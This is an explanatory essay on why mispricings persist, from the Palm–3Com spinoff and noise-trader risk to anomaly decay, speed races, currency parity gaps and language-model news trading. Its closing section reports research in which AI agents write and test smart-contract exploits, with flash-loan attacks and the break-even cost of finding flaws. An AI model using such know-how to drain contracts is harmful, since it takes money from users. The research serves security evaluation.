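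Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com. But 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. At these prices, the rest of 3Com was worth −$63 a share, or about −$22 billion in total, although it was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* wrote about the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted until May.

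A trader could profit from the gap by buying one 3Com share and shorting (borrowing and selling) 1.525 Palm shares. The short sale would bring in $63 more than the 3Com share cost, and the trader could repay the loan with the Palm shares that 3Com handed out. But Palm shares were hard to borrow. Only 5% of them were on the market, and individual investors, who rarely lend their shares, held many of those. Brokerage firms and institutions had generally agreed not to lend theirs immediately after Palm's public offering. 3Com could not lend its own 95% because it had not registered those shares for public trading.

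Palm shares became available to borrow only slowly. Short sales amounted to 19% of the Palm shares on the market in mid-March, 45% a month later and 148% in mid-July. (The figure can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again.) The price gap narrowed as short selling grew, which suggests that the shortage of shares to borrow had kept it open. It closed completely on 9 May, the day after 3Com announced that it would distribute the shares in July, months earlier than expected.

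Borrowing Palm shares was also expensive. *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) uses a large broker's records to show that it cost about 25% a year from 10 April to 9 May, and about 50% a year after that.

Palm was not the only case. Lamont and Thaler examined 18 companies that sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and promised to distribute the rest. In six cases, the parent's market value was clearly less than that of its stake in the subsidiary. Tinbergen Institute's *An article in The Wall Street Journal refers to paper* (2018) describes a more extreme example, in which investors paid up to nine times the share price implied by traded rights to the share. The most likely reason was again a shortage of shares to borrow.

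### The no-arbitrage band

Let g be the price gap as a percentage of the position, k the total cost of trading, b the monthly cost of borrowing, and T the number of months until the gap closes. The profit from the trade is

g − k − bT

so the trade pays only if g is greater than k + bT. The same costs apply when the other asset is the expensive one. Any gap between −(k + bT) and k + bT is therefore safe from arbitrage, and this range is called the no-arbitrage band. In the notation used earlier for exploits, g is the gain G, and k + bT is the cost C.

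Suppose the gap is 3%, trading costs 1%, borrowing costs 0.5% a month, and the gap takes five months to close. The trade loses 0.5%. If the borrowing cost halves, the trade earns 0.75%, but if the trading cost halves instead, it only breaks even. At the original costs, the trade would be profitable if the gap closed in less than four months. A trader can look up the fees in advance but has to guess how long the gap will take to close.

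The Palm gap was usually too small to exploit at a profit. By 17 March it had shrunk to $16.26 per 3Com share, or about 19% of the price of the Palm shares a trader would have to sell. Traders could also bet against Palm without borrowing shares by using options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. But traders who sold Palm this way effectively received 21% less than the market price for August and 29% less for November, and both discounts were larger than the gap. There were brief exceptions, and Lamont personally made money from some of them.

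These costs explain why arbitrageurs did not close the gap, but not why anyone bought Palm shares at such a high price. Lamont and Thaler argue that the buyers were irrational or badly informed. They add that prices can be very wrong even when a market offers no easy profits.

### When the gap can widen

Unlike a fee, risk can deter traders from a trade that would be profitable on average. Some of that risk comes from other investors. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models a market with noise traders, who mistake meaningless signals for information. If noise traders have pushed a price too low, they may push it even lower before it recovers. A trader who buys the asset and then has to sell at that lower price loses money despite being right about the asset's value.

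Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend r forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time, so its price never moves. The supply of the second is fixed, so its price depends on demand. Investors hold their assets for one period and then sell them to the next generation, whose mood they cannot predict. If the noise traders' errors average zero, the second asset's average price is

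1 − 2γμ²σ² / ( r(1 + r)² )

where μ is the share of investors who are noise traders, σ is the standard deviation of their errors about the next price, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1, r = 0.05 and γ = 1, the average price is $0.91. If σ doubles, it falls to $0.64. The dividends are certain in both cases, so the whole discount is compensation for the risk that opinions will change.

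The shares of Royal Dutch and Shell are the standard example of this risk. The two companies merged their operations but kept separate shares, with 60% of the combined cash flow going to Royal Dutch and 40% to Shell. Royal Dutch should therefore have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. *Examples of Dual Listed Companies and Puzzles in their Pricing* (2003) reports that the actual ratio was off by an average of 9.5% between 1980 and 1995. Benefits Canada, a pensions magazine, mentions deviations of up to 35%.

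In *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, Froot and Dabora (1998) found that when the market where one such twin share traded most rose, that twin tended to become more expensive relative to the other. Tax differences between investors explained some of the facts, but currency movements, voting rights and several other candidates did not. Changes in local investors' mood are one remaining possibility. In *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual listed companies*, de Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal summarize this and earlier work, and say that fundamental factors such as taxes and voting rights are not enough to explain the size of the price gaps.

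Unlike Palm and 3Com, Royal Dutch and Shell had no date on which one share would turn into the other. Suppose a trader buys $100 of Shell and shorts $110 of Royal Dutch, and the two positions represent the same cash flow. If the premium on Royal Dutch rises from 10% to 35% and Shell's price stays the same, the trader is down $25. The premium might then take years to fall. Levy and Yagil (2005) found in *The informational content of article publication* that the mispricing took nine years to disappear after researchers published studies of it.

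Trading costs may have been an obstacle as well as noise-trader risk. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003) reports that an earlier study by Rosenthal and Young found that trading costs alone would have made it unprofitable to trade on the gap in the 1980s.

De Long and colleagues' model also doesn't fit the twins exactly, because it requires the noise to affect the whole market. If each small asset had its own unrelated noise, arbitrageurs could spread their money over many price gaps, and the risks would largely cancel out. The model therefore applies to a price gap between two companies only if the traders who understand the gap cannot diversify this way.

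### Waiting for other traders

Traders may also hesitate because they don't know when others will act. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, consider a mispricing that no single trader can correct, so it lasts until enough traders have bet against it. Traders discover the mispricing at different times, and none knows how many others already have.

Each trader pays a cost for holding the position, so betting early is expensive. Betting too late means missing the correction. The best time to act is when

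(perceived chance of a correction per month) × (size of the gap) = monthly holding cost

If an asset is mispriced by 10% and holding a position against the mispricing costs 0.5% a month, a trader waits to trade until the chance of a correction reaches 5% a month. If the asset is mispriced by 25%, a 2% chance is enough, so larger mispricings are corrected sooner. Each trader's delay makes an early correction less likely, which gives the others a reason to wait longer.

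A mispricing can persist even after every trader knows that the price is wrong. The last trader to find out may think that nobody else has noticed yet. Even once that trader can be sure that everyone knows, the others can't be sure that everyone has realized this. An announcement might not solve the problem, because traders would have reason to distrust it. Anyone who already holds a position profits from persuading others to follow.

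In this model, the mispricing always ends, because the traders together have enough money to correct it if they trade at about the same time.

### Trading with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, drop the assumption that traders have enough money. Even a trade with a certain profit can need more cash before it pays off. They give the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second has to deposit 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay in another 5,000 marks immediately, although the two prices must eventually meet.

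Most arbitrageurs manage money for clients who don't understand the trades in detail. The clients see only the results, so they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or bad judgement. They may reasonably withdraw money after a loss, even if it came from the mispricing widening, which made the trade more attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny's model has three periods and one unit of an asset. The example below uses their numbers, multiplied by 100.

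1. The asset will be worth $100 in period 3, and the arbitrageurs know this. In period 1, pessimistic investors are willing to spend only $70 on it. The arbitrageurs have $20 of clients' money and spend it all, so the price is $90, and they own 22.2% of the asset.
2. In period 2, the pessimists may come to their senses, in which case the price rises to $100. Otherwise they become more pessimistic and spend only $60.
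3. If the price falls, the arbitrageurs' funds shrink by a dollars for every dollar they lose. One dollar is the loss itself, and clients withdraw the other a − 1 dollars. With a period 2 price of p, the remaining funds are F = 20 − 20a(1 − p/90).
4. The new price is what both groups spend, so p = 60 + F. Solving the two equations together gives the price after all losses and withdrawals.

The table shows the outcome in period 2 if the pessimism deepens, assuming that the arbitrageurs were fully invested in period 1.

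| Clients' response to a loss | Price | Arbitrageurs' funds | Share of the asset they own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the lost money | $80.00 | $20.00 | 25.0% |
| Neither add nor withdraw money (a = 1) | $77.14 | $17.14 | 22.2% |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost (a = 1.2) | $76.36 | $16.36 | 21.4% |
| Withdraw a dollar per dollar lost (a = 2) | $72.00 | $12.00 | 16.7% |

Arbitrageurs buy more of the asset as it gets cheaper if clients replace the losses, but they have to sell when the gap between price and value is widest if clients withdraw money. At $76.36, the asset offers a certain return of 31% by period 3, compared with 11% at the original price of $90, yet the arbitrageurs own less of it than before. Their sales lower the price further, which increases losses and withdrawals. When a is 2, each extra dollar of pessimism lowers the price by $1.80.

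Arbitrageurs who expect this may keep some cash in reserve. With a = 1.2, they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above about 35%. At a chance of 50%, they invest only $17.43 at first, so the price in period 1 is $87.43 instead of $90. If pessimism then deepens, the price falls to $77.66, slightly higher than it would be without the reserve. Fear of withdrawals therefore widens the initial mispricing but limits how much it grows if pessimism deepens.

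Shleifer and Vishny think something similar happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialized in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money as prices kept falling, and had to sell. Bank shares then earned very high returns, but many of these funds had not survived that long. This is a plausible illustration, but less clear-cut than Palm, because nobody could calculate what a bank share was worth.

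The strength of the effect depends on how quickly money can leave or enter. Some funds don't let clients withdraw for one to three years, although lenders often demand repayment sooner. Traders with their own money can buy when others have to sell, but Shleifer and Vishny doubt that enough of them will, because few outsiders have the specialized knowledge that arbitrage requires. In some versions of the model, withdrawals don't make prices less accurate. If prices recover gradually, early profits attract new money, which speeds up the rest of the recovery.

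Abreu and Brunnermeier found that larger gaps between price and value close sooner, whereas here a large gap can weaken the traders who would close it. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about traders' capital. A wider gap encourages traders who still have capital to bet on its closing, but those who have already made that bet lose capital as the gap widens.

### Mispricing that pays for its own discovery

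The traders discussed so far knew about the mispricing or learned of it for free. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered traders who have to pay for information. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, and without research, prices couldn't reflect its results. Prices therefore can't be fully accurate as long as research costs money.

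In their model, traders can either pay for information about an asset or try to infer it from the price. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from revealing everything. More traders buy the information until the last one gains nothing by doing so. If some traders pay and others don't,

(uncertainty given only the price) / (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2Ac)

Uncertainty is the variance of the asset's value, c is the cost of the research, and A measures how much traders dislike risk. When A times c is 0.05, a trader who knows only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who paid for the research. This difference approaches zero as the cost of the research does.

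The cost of research widens the no-arbitrage band. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find and check a mispricing, and a fund can invest $5 million before its own trades close the gap. The gap has to exceed the other costs by two percentage points to be worth looking for. If the fund could invest $50 million, 0.2 points would be enough. For the same research cost, small markets can therefore have larger mispricings than big ones.

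This explains errors that are hard to find, but not the Palm mispricing, which any newspaper reader could calculate. Anomalies can also persist after they are published. Shleifer and Vishny argue that investors are slow to act on a published pattern when its returns are noisy, because it takes years to tell whether the pattern is real.

### Mispricing or a reward for risk

Some apparent mispricings may not be errors. Value stocks, which are cheap relative to measures such as the company's earnings or assets, have historically earned more than fashionable "glamour" stocks. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argue that cheap companies are more exposed to some kind of financial distress that investors dislike, so their shares have to offer higher returns. On this view, a trader who bought value stocks and shorted glamour stocks would be paid for taking on that risk.

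It is hard to prove that a stock is mispriced, because any test needs a theory of what the correct price would be. If value stocks earn more than the theory predicts, either the price or the theory may be wrong. Shleifer and Vishny suggest looking at volatile stocks. If investors price risk correctly, stocks with more risk specific to the company should earn at least as much as others. If that risk keeps arbitrageurs away, volatile stocks can stay overpriced and earn less. Glamour stocks, the expensive counterparts of value stocks, are more volatile than average and earn less, which favours the second explanation. Value investing is also risky in the short run. Shleifer and Vishny put the odds that value stocks beat the market in a given year at only about 60%, which could deter a fund manager whose clients check the results every year.

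Palm is a better test because comparing its price with 3Com's requires no theory of correct prices. Lamont and Thaler's strategy of buying the parents and shorting the subsidiaries would have earned an average of 10% a month before the cost of borrowing shares. Adjusting for ordinary market risk barely changed the result, but it rests on only 21 months of data.

Cherkes and colleagues argue that even Palm's price was rational. The owner of a traded Palm share could collect fees by lending it out, but 3Com couldn't lend its Palm shares, so the traded shares were worth more. When 3Com announced that it would distribute its Palm shares earlier than planned, there was less time left to collect fees. This explains why Palm fell by almost 10% the next day, while 3Com rose by more than 10%. Also as they would expect, a $1 change in Palm's price went with an average change in 3Com's of $0.90 before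 the announcement and $1.30 after it.

But lending fees can't justify the price for every owner. Each time someone lends out a share, the borrower sells it to a new owner, so the number of shares that haven't been lent out always equals the number the company issued. Owners who earned no fees could have bought Palm more cheaply through 3Com. Cherkes and colleagues calculate what such an owner would have had to believe on 21 March to prefer Palm. For example, the owner could have believed that there was a 30% chance 3Com would cancel the distribution, and that cancelling would destroy 57% of the value of the Palm shares 3Com held. The 30% figure has some support, since prices failed to converge in 30% of similar cases in an earlier study. The 57% loss seems very high, and Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge that an outside observer might not find these beliefs reasonable. Their evidence explains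 well why arbitrageurs stayed away, but is less convincing about why people bought Palm and never lent it out.

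## What happened to mispricings as trading became cheaper and faster

Trading shares costs far less today than when Palm went public, and computers react to price changes within milliseconds. If costs keep a mispricing open, cheaper trading should shrink it. Traders should exploit any gap wider than the no-arbitrage band until it narrows to about the width of the band. Many mispricings have shrunk roughly this way. But some reopen as fast as traders close them, and some of the largest appeared only after 2008.

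### What publication did to known patterns

Researchers have published hundreds of patterns, often called anomalies, that predict which shares will earn more than others. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that did well over the past year to keep doing well. Many traders learn about a pattern at about the same time when it is published, so publication shows what happens when a possible mispricing becomes easy to find.

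*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracks 97 of these patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, it calculates the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. This return averaged 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered. Compared with those periods, it was 26% lower between their end and the study's publication, a gap of almost five years on average, and 58% lower after publication.

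A pattern that was only luck should vanish in new data, whether or not anyone has read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain, since some traders probably saw drafts before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the papers. Short selling supports this, because traders shifted toward shorting the shares that the patterns marked as overpriced. In the original period, they shorted these shares slightly more than those marked as underpriced, and the difference roughly tripled after publication.

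After publication, returns were also higher where trading was expensive, in patterns concentrated in shares that are hard to trade or carry a lot of company-specific risk. Returns fell most for the patterns that had originally earned the most, as expected if traders went after the most profitable ones first. If the returns had been fair compensation for bearing risk, as Fama and French argue for value stocks, publication should not have changed them.

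When McLean and Pontiff compared published and unpublished patterns within the same month, returns were still 53% lower after publication, so a general decline in returns over the years does not explain the result. The fall was largest in the third and fourth years after publication, which suggests that traders took time to act, although estimates for single years are imprecise.

### How much of the decline was luck

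Journals prefer striking results, so they select patterns on a noisy measurement. This is regressional Goodhart, and the formula given earlier for reward models applies here too. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, measure each pattern's average return in standard errors, which gives the noise a variance of 1. If the true returns of researchers' ideas average zero and have a variance of σ², then on average

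true return = measured return × σ² / (σ² + 1)

The paper's simplest estimate puts σ at about 3, so 90% of a typical published return is real. The estimate is high because many published returns are far too large to be luck. Of the 207 patterns in the data, 74 had average returns more than four standard errors above zero. Luck alone would produce an average that large about once in 16,000 tries.

In more elaborate models, the exaggeration is 10% to 15%. Chen and Zimmermann therefore attribute about 12 percentage points of a 50% long-run decline to luck, and the other 38 to a real fall in returns. The timing supports their conclusion, because the effect of luck should disappear within months, but the average return was down by about 25% three years after the original data ended, 40% after five years and 50% after ten.

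Other researchers have been much more sceptical. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most findings in financial economics are probably false. Hou, Xue and Zhang reported in 2020 that 65% of 452 anomalies failed a standard test of significance. Chen and Zimmermann reply that Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model implies that only about 6% of published patterns are false, because a true pattern can easily fail a very strict test. The original papers had clearly shown significant returns for only about 26% of the 452 anomalies, so many of those that failed the 2020 test had never been clearly shown to be significant.

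It is uncertain exactly how much of the drop in returns came from luck and how much from trading. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that, given the drop before publication, luck could explain anywhere from none to 46% of the original returns. McLean and Pontiff's estimates also changed after their 2013 draft, which covered 82 patterns. In that draft, they estimated a drop of about 10% before publication and 35% after it. The part they attribute to trading changed less, from 25 percentage points in the draft to 32 later.

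Newer patterns also fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) studied the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by its volatility, for 72 anomalies. The loss in this ratio grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Traders may now respond faster to new papers, or later researchers may have had to search through more data to find anything, which produces more results that are due to chance.

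### What cheaper trading removed

In 2001, American stock exchanges finished switching their prices from fractions of a dollar to cents, which allowed a much smaller gap between buying and selling prices. In *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity*, Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014) found that the average return on a strategy based on prominent anomalies roughly halved after this change. They link the decline to growth in hedge fund money, short selling and trading volume.

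In *Have Capital Market Anomalies Worldwide Attenuated*, however, Auer and Rottmann (2018) tested four anomalies in 21 developed markets with different statistical methods and found no robust decline in the United States or in most of the other countries. The effects of cheaper trading are also hard to separate from those of publishing the anomalies. The average publication year in McLean and Pontiff's sample was 2000, so the two often happened at nearly the same time.

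A more direct approach is to calculate what each strategy would have cost to trade. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2015) does this for 23 well-known strategies, mostly from 1963 onwards. The cost depends mainly on turnover, the share of its holdings that a strategy replaces each month. The table gives monthly averages for four of the strategies.

| Strategy | Turnover | Return before costs | Trading costs | Return after costs |
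|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: buy shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value | 2.9% | 0.47% | 0.05% | 0.42% |
| Momentum: buy the past year's winners | 34.5% | 1.33% | 0.65% | 0.68% |
| Reversal: buy last month's losers within each industry | 90.3% | 0.98% | 1.78% | −0.80% |
| Reversal, using only shares with low company-specific volatility | 94.0% | 1.25% | 1.06% | 0.19% |

Of the 23 strategies, 20 had average returns at least two standard errors above zero before costs, but only nine did after costs. The ordinary reversal strategy earned almost 1% a month before costs, more than twice as much as the value strategy, but would have lost money after them. Its costs would have had to be 45% lower for it to break even. Costs did fall sharply after 2000, apart from a spike during the 2008 crisis, so an average over five decades could hide a profitable period. But lower costs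 would have made the strategy profitable only if its return before costs stayed high enough to exceed them.

Traders can also lower their own costs. The most effective method that Novy-Marx and Velikov tested was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping it. For instance, a trader might buy a share when it enters the top tenth of the ranking but sell it only when it drops out of the top fifth. With such methods, most strategies that replaced less than half of their holdings each month made significant profits after costs, while few of the faster ones did.

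A profitable strategy can absorb only so much money before traders' own trades move prices enough to erase the profit. Novy-Marx and Velikov estimate that strategies based on company size or profitability could each take more than $100 billion of new money on each side (shares bought and shares shorted). Momentum could take about $5 billion, and the fastest-trading strategies only a few hundred million. A large fund may therefore ignore a mispricing that a small fund could still profit from.

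*Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) studies 120 anomalies and finds that, after publication and net of trading costs, the average strategy lost 0.03% a month. With designs that reduce trading costs, the average strategy instead made between 0.04% and 0.13% a month. On average, the remaining mispricing was worth about as much as it cost to exploit, which is roughly what the no-arbitrage band predicts.

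### Why faster trading left a gap in place

Some mispricings last only a fraction of a second. Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through a futures contract known as ES or a fund known as SPY. Both follow the same index, so their prices move together over longer intervals, but not over a millisecond, because one price changes before the other. A trader who sees the futures price rise can sell the future and buy the fund before the fund's price changes.

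Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied these mispricings in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, using data recorded to the millisecond. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median mispricing lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profitability of these mispricings stayed constant over the same years.

Faster trading can close price gaps sooner without making them less profitable. Suppose the futures price jumps, and the first firm to react can make $1,000 by trading the fund before its price catches up. One firm reacts in 10 milliseconds and its nearest rival in 12, so the first firm makes the $1,000. The rival then buys a better connection and reacts in 8 milliseconds. At the next such jump, the rival makes the $1,000 and the gap closes 2 milliseconds sooner. Neither firm's speed affects how often the futures price jumps or how far, so the opportunities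 remain as frequent and as profitable as before.

Each of these gaps is new, whereas with the anomalies above, a trader who buys underpriced shares raises their price and leaves less profit for the next trader. The gaps arise because exchanges let prices change at any moment and process orders one at a time. Even if every trader sees the futures price jump simultaneously, the exchange must process one order first. Whoever offered to sell the fund at the old price and did not cancel in time loses money. Competition determines who collects that money and encourages firms to spend more on speed. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds could have exploited a typical gap in 2005 but would have been far too slow in 2011, although the flaw was just as valuable to the fastest firm.

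Budish and colleagues propose changing the rule that creates the gaps, so that an exchange collects orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then matches them all at a single price. Traders who notice a jump would have to compete by offering a better price. A firm 1 millisecond faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only if the jump came so late in the interval that its order arrived in time and theirs did not, which would happen for about 1% of jumps.

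### When exploiting a gap became more expensive

In currency markets, known gaps became larger after 2008. The relevant rule is covered interest parity. Lending in any two currencies should earn the same return once a contract has removed the exchange-rate risk. Suppose a dollar buys S euros today, and a forward contract fixes the rate for changing the money back in a year at F euros per dollar. Then

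1 + dollar interest rate = (1 + euro interest rate) × S/F

Suppose the one-year interest rate is 2% in dollars and zero in euros, and a dollar buys one euro today. The one-year forward rate should then be 0.9804 euros per dollar. If it is 0.9775 instead, a trader can borrow dollars at 2%, change them into euros, lend the euros and earn 2.30% by changing them back under a forward contract. On $100 million, the profit after interest is about $300,000 a year, and the trader knows every price at the start.

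The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this rule in 1923, and an AQR summary of later research says it held most of the time before the 2008 financial crisis. Since then, it has failed persistently for the major currencies. The market is well known and easy to trade in, and turnover in currency forwards and similar contracts was about $3 trillion a day in the early 2010s.

*Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, 2018) found that neither trading costs nor the risk of default explains the gaps between major currencies. Its evidence points to banking regulation. After the crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital, even against very safe trades. Suppose a bank must fund 3% of the trade above with its shareholders' money, and shareholders want a return 10 percentage points higher than lenders do. The $100 million trade then requires $3 million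 of capital, which costs an extra $300,000 a year and uses up the whole profit.

The best evidence that regulatory costs contribute to the gaps is that the gaps are especially large for contracts that will be on banks' balance sheets at the end of a quarter, when banks report their figures. A contract that ends just before that date carries nearly the same risks and trading costs as one that ends just after it. They differ mainly in regulatory cost, so that cost probably causes the difference in price.

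Factors other than regulation also affect the gap. In a 2017 presentation, Du and colleagues said that the cost of using banks as intermediaries interacts with global imbalances, so the gap also depends on how unevenly demand for borrowing and investing is spread across currencies. Later work, such as *Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, examines a broader set of economic and financial causes. But nothing suggests that banks became less able to do the trade. They had better computers than in 2007, and the gap stayed open because exploiting it used up capital that had become more expensive.

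### Too many traders in the same positions

Traders who find the same mispricings also put one another at risk. McLean and Pontiff found that before a pattern was published, its returns tended to move with those of other unpublished patterns but not with those of published ones, and that this reversed after publication. A likely reason is that the same funds traded many of the published patterns, so money flowing into or out of those funds affected all those patterns at once.

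In August 2007, many funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, although the stock market moved much less. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its buying to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had also shorted. The other funds lost money on both sides and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further. Much of the movement soon reversed, but funds did not benefit from the reversal on positions they had already closed.

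Shrinking mispricings had made the funds more fragile, because many borrowed more to keep their returns up. If a strategy's annual return falls from 8% to 2%, a fund needs positions four times as large to earn its clients the same amount before interest. A 5% loss on those positions then costs clients 20% of their money instead of 5%. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, losses can force traders to sell just when the mispricing is largest. A small mispricing can therefore grow suddenly if the traders who keep it small all have to close their positions at once.

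### Language models as traders

Share prices can be slow to reflect news because reading it quickly and correctly takes skill. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested whether language models could be used to profit from the delay. They asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The headlines were about 4,123 American companies and dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended.

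For overnight news, the simulated strategy bought shares with good headlines when the market opened, shorted those with bad ones, and closed the positions the same day. It earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Prices kept moving in the predicted direction for about two days, especially for small companies and after bad news, where limits to arbitrage are usually strongest. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could have exploited this in practice.

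The strategy performed much better with more capable models. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with GPT-3.5, but negative with older models such as GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT. Prices reflected earnings reports and clinical trial results almost immediately, but were slow to reflect news of insiders trading their company's shares. Few traders seem to interpret news of insider trades well, and it was also where GPT-4 improved most on GPT-3.5 in predicting the market's first reaction.

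The profits then shrank as language models spread. The Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the models made prices more accurate, but acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. The largest drop came between 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. The figures are also noisy. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 2 for a single quarter and about 1.5 for five months, so the whole decline is only about twice its standard error. Nobody could have earned the early profits with GPT-4, which was not released until 2023, but they indicate how much mispricing a reader of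 its quality could have found.

In studies of this kind, apparent forecasting skill can also come from memorized training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on news from before its training data ended. The model's answers to a question designed to test only recall were enough to predict share returns. Such a model would seem to lose its forecasting ability once the test moved past its training data, and a researcher could easily mistake that loss for the market becoming more efficient. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this problem by using only headlines from after their model's training data ended.

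Research from 2026 has not settled whether trading with language models is removing these opportunities. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) still finds some price drift after earnings and analyst news, and warns that a naive reading of this drift would mislead traders who rely on language models. Lopez-Lira and Tang, by contrast, found almost no drift after earnings reports. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent's assessments predict stock returns. Profits from reading headlines could still be falling, since a more capable system may find mispricings that a simple reading of the news would miss.

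## Smart contracts and the break-even price of an exploit

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out exactly as its code specifies. It runs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions copied across many computers. Some smart contracts work as exchanges or lenders, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the assets they hold at more than $100 billion. The code acts as the proxy reward and the programmers' intention is the true objective, so a flaw is a gap between what the contract pays for and what its programmers meant it to pay for.

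One contract had a function meant to show users their reward from a trade. The developers forgot to make it read-only, so every call added tokens to the user's balance. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found this flaw in a December 2025 study for Anthropic. They also describe a much costlier flaw in the exchange Balancer, a rounding error that an attacker used to take more than $120 million.

Smart contracts are unusual because the reward is cash, so researchers can measure the cost and gain of an exploit in dollars. The code is also public, and anyone can test an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain before using it. Attackers compete to find the same flaws, and the first to exploit one may leave nothing for the rest.

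### Exploits that need no capital

Scarce capital limits arbitrage in ordinary markets, but on a blockchain, flash loans largely remove this limit. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction, which can contain many steps. If the borrower doesn't repay by the last step, the blockchain cancels every step, including the loan, so the lender can't lose money to a default.

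*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that one large lender charged a 0.09% fee and had more than $1 billion available, so borrowing $10 million cost $9,000. Most borrowers used the loans for ordinary purposes such as arbitrage. In July 2020, one borrowed about $2 million, traded it through two markets whose prices differed slightly, and kept about $16,000. Prices couldn't move between the steps, so the trader avoided the risk that the gap would change before the trade was complete.

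Flash loans also made some exploits much more profitable. On 18 February 2020, a trader borrowed about $2.1 million and used part of it to distort a price that a lending platform relied on. The platform then lent the trader far more than the collateral was worth. The trader repaid the flash loan and kept about $635,000, after paying $119 in transaction fees. Qin and colleagues calculate that the trader could have made $1.1 million by choosing better amounts. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven later attacks that involved flash loans. Each caused losses of between $24 million and $200 million, and the total was $647 million.

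### The break-even value

When capital is this cheap, the main cost of an exploit is finding the flaw. Suppose it costs c to examine a contract, and a share p of contracts have a flaw that the search will find and can use. As with exploits in training, the average cost of finding one is the cost of a single try divided by its chance of success, here c/p. The search pays if the average gain from an exploit, G, satisfies

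G > c/p

At $3 per contract and one usable flaw in 1,000 contracts, an exploit must yield more than $3,000 to be profitable. If the cost per contract halves, or the agent finds twice as many flaws, the break-even value falls to $1,500.

The cost of searching protects a flaw only until someone finds it. An attacker who already knows about a flaw in a contract holding $2,000 only has to pay the transaction fee, and will exploit the flaw if it yields more than that. Finding one flaw can also reveal others, because developers often copy code. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took $1.12 million through a flaw, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for the same weakness elsewhere.

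### Attackers and bounty hunters

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) measured what such a search costs with language models. Their system, A1, lets a model read a contract's code, write an exploit and test it on a copy of the blockchain. They ran six models twice on each of 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited, allowing up to five attempts per run. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts.

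OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model, succeeded in 54% of runs at an average cost of $3.59 per run. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 15% of runs, but each run cost only a few cents. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore cost much less per successful exploit, but it exploited only eight of the contracts, compared with 23 for o3-pro. Attackers could use a cheap model for easy flaws and pay for a better one only when a contract holds enough money.

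Gervais and Zhou then imagine an attacker and a defender who use the same tool, pay $3 per contract and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The attacker now loses half the flaws to the defender, so the break-even value of a flaw doubles from $3,000 to $6,000. The defender reports flaws for a bounty, typically 10% of the money at risk, and so breaks even only at $60,000. If flaws are worth $20,000 each, searching for them is profitable for the attacker but not for the defender.

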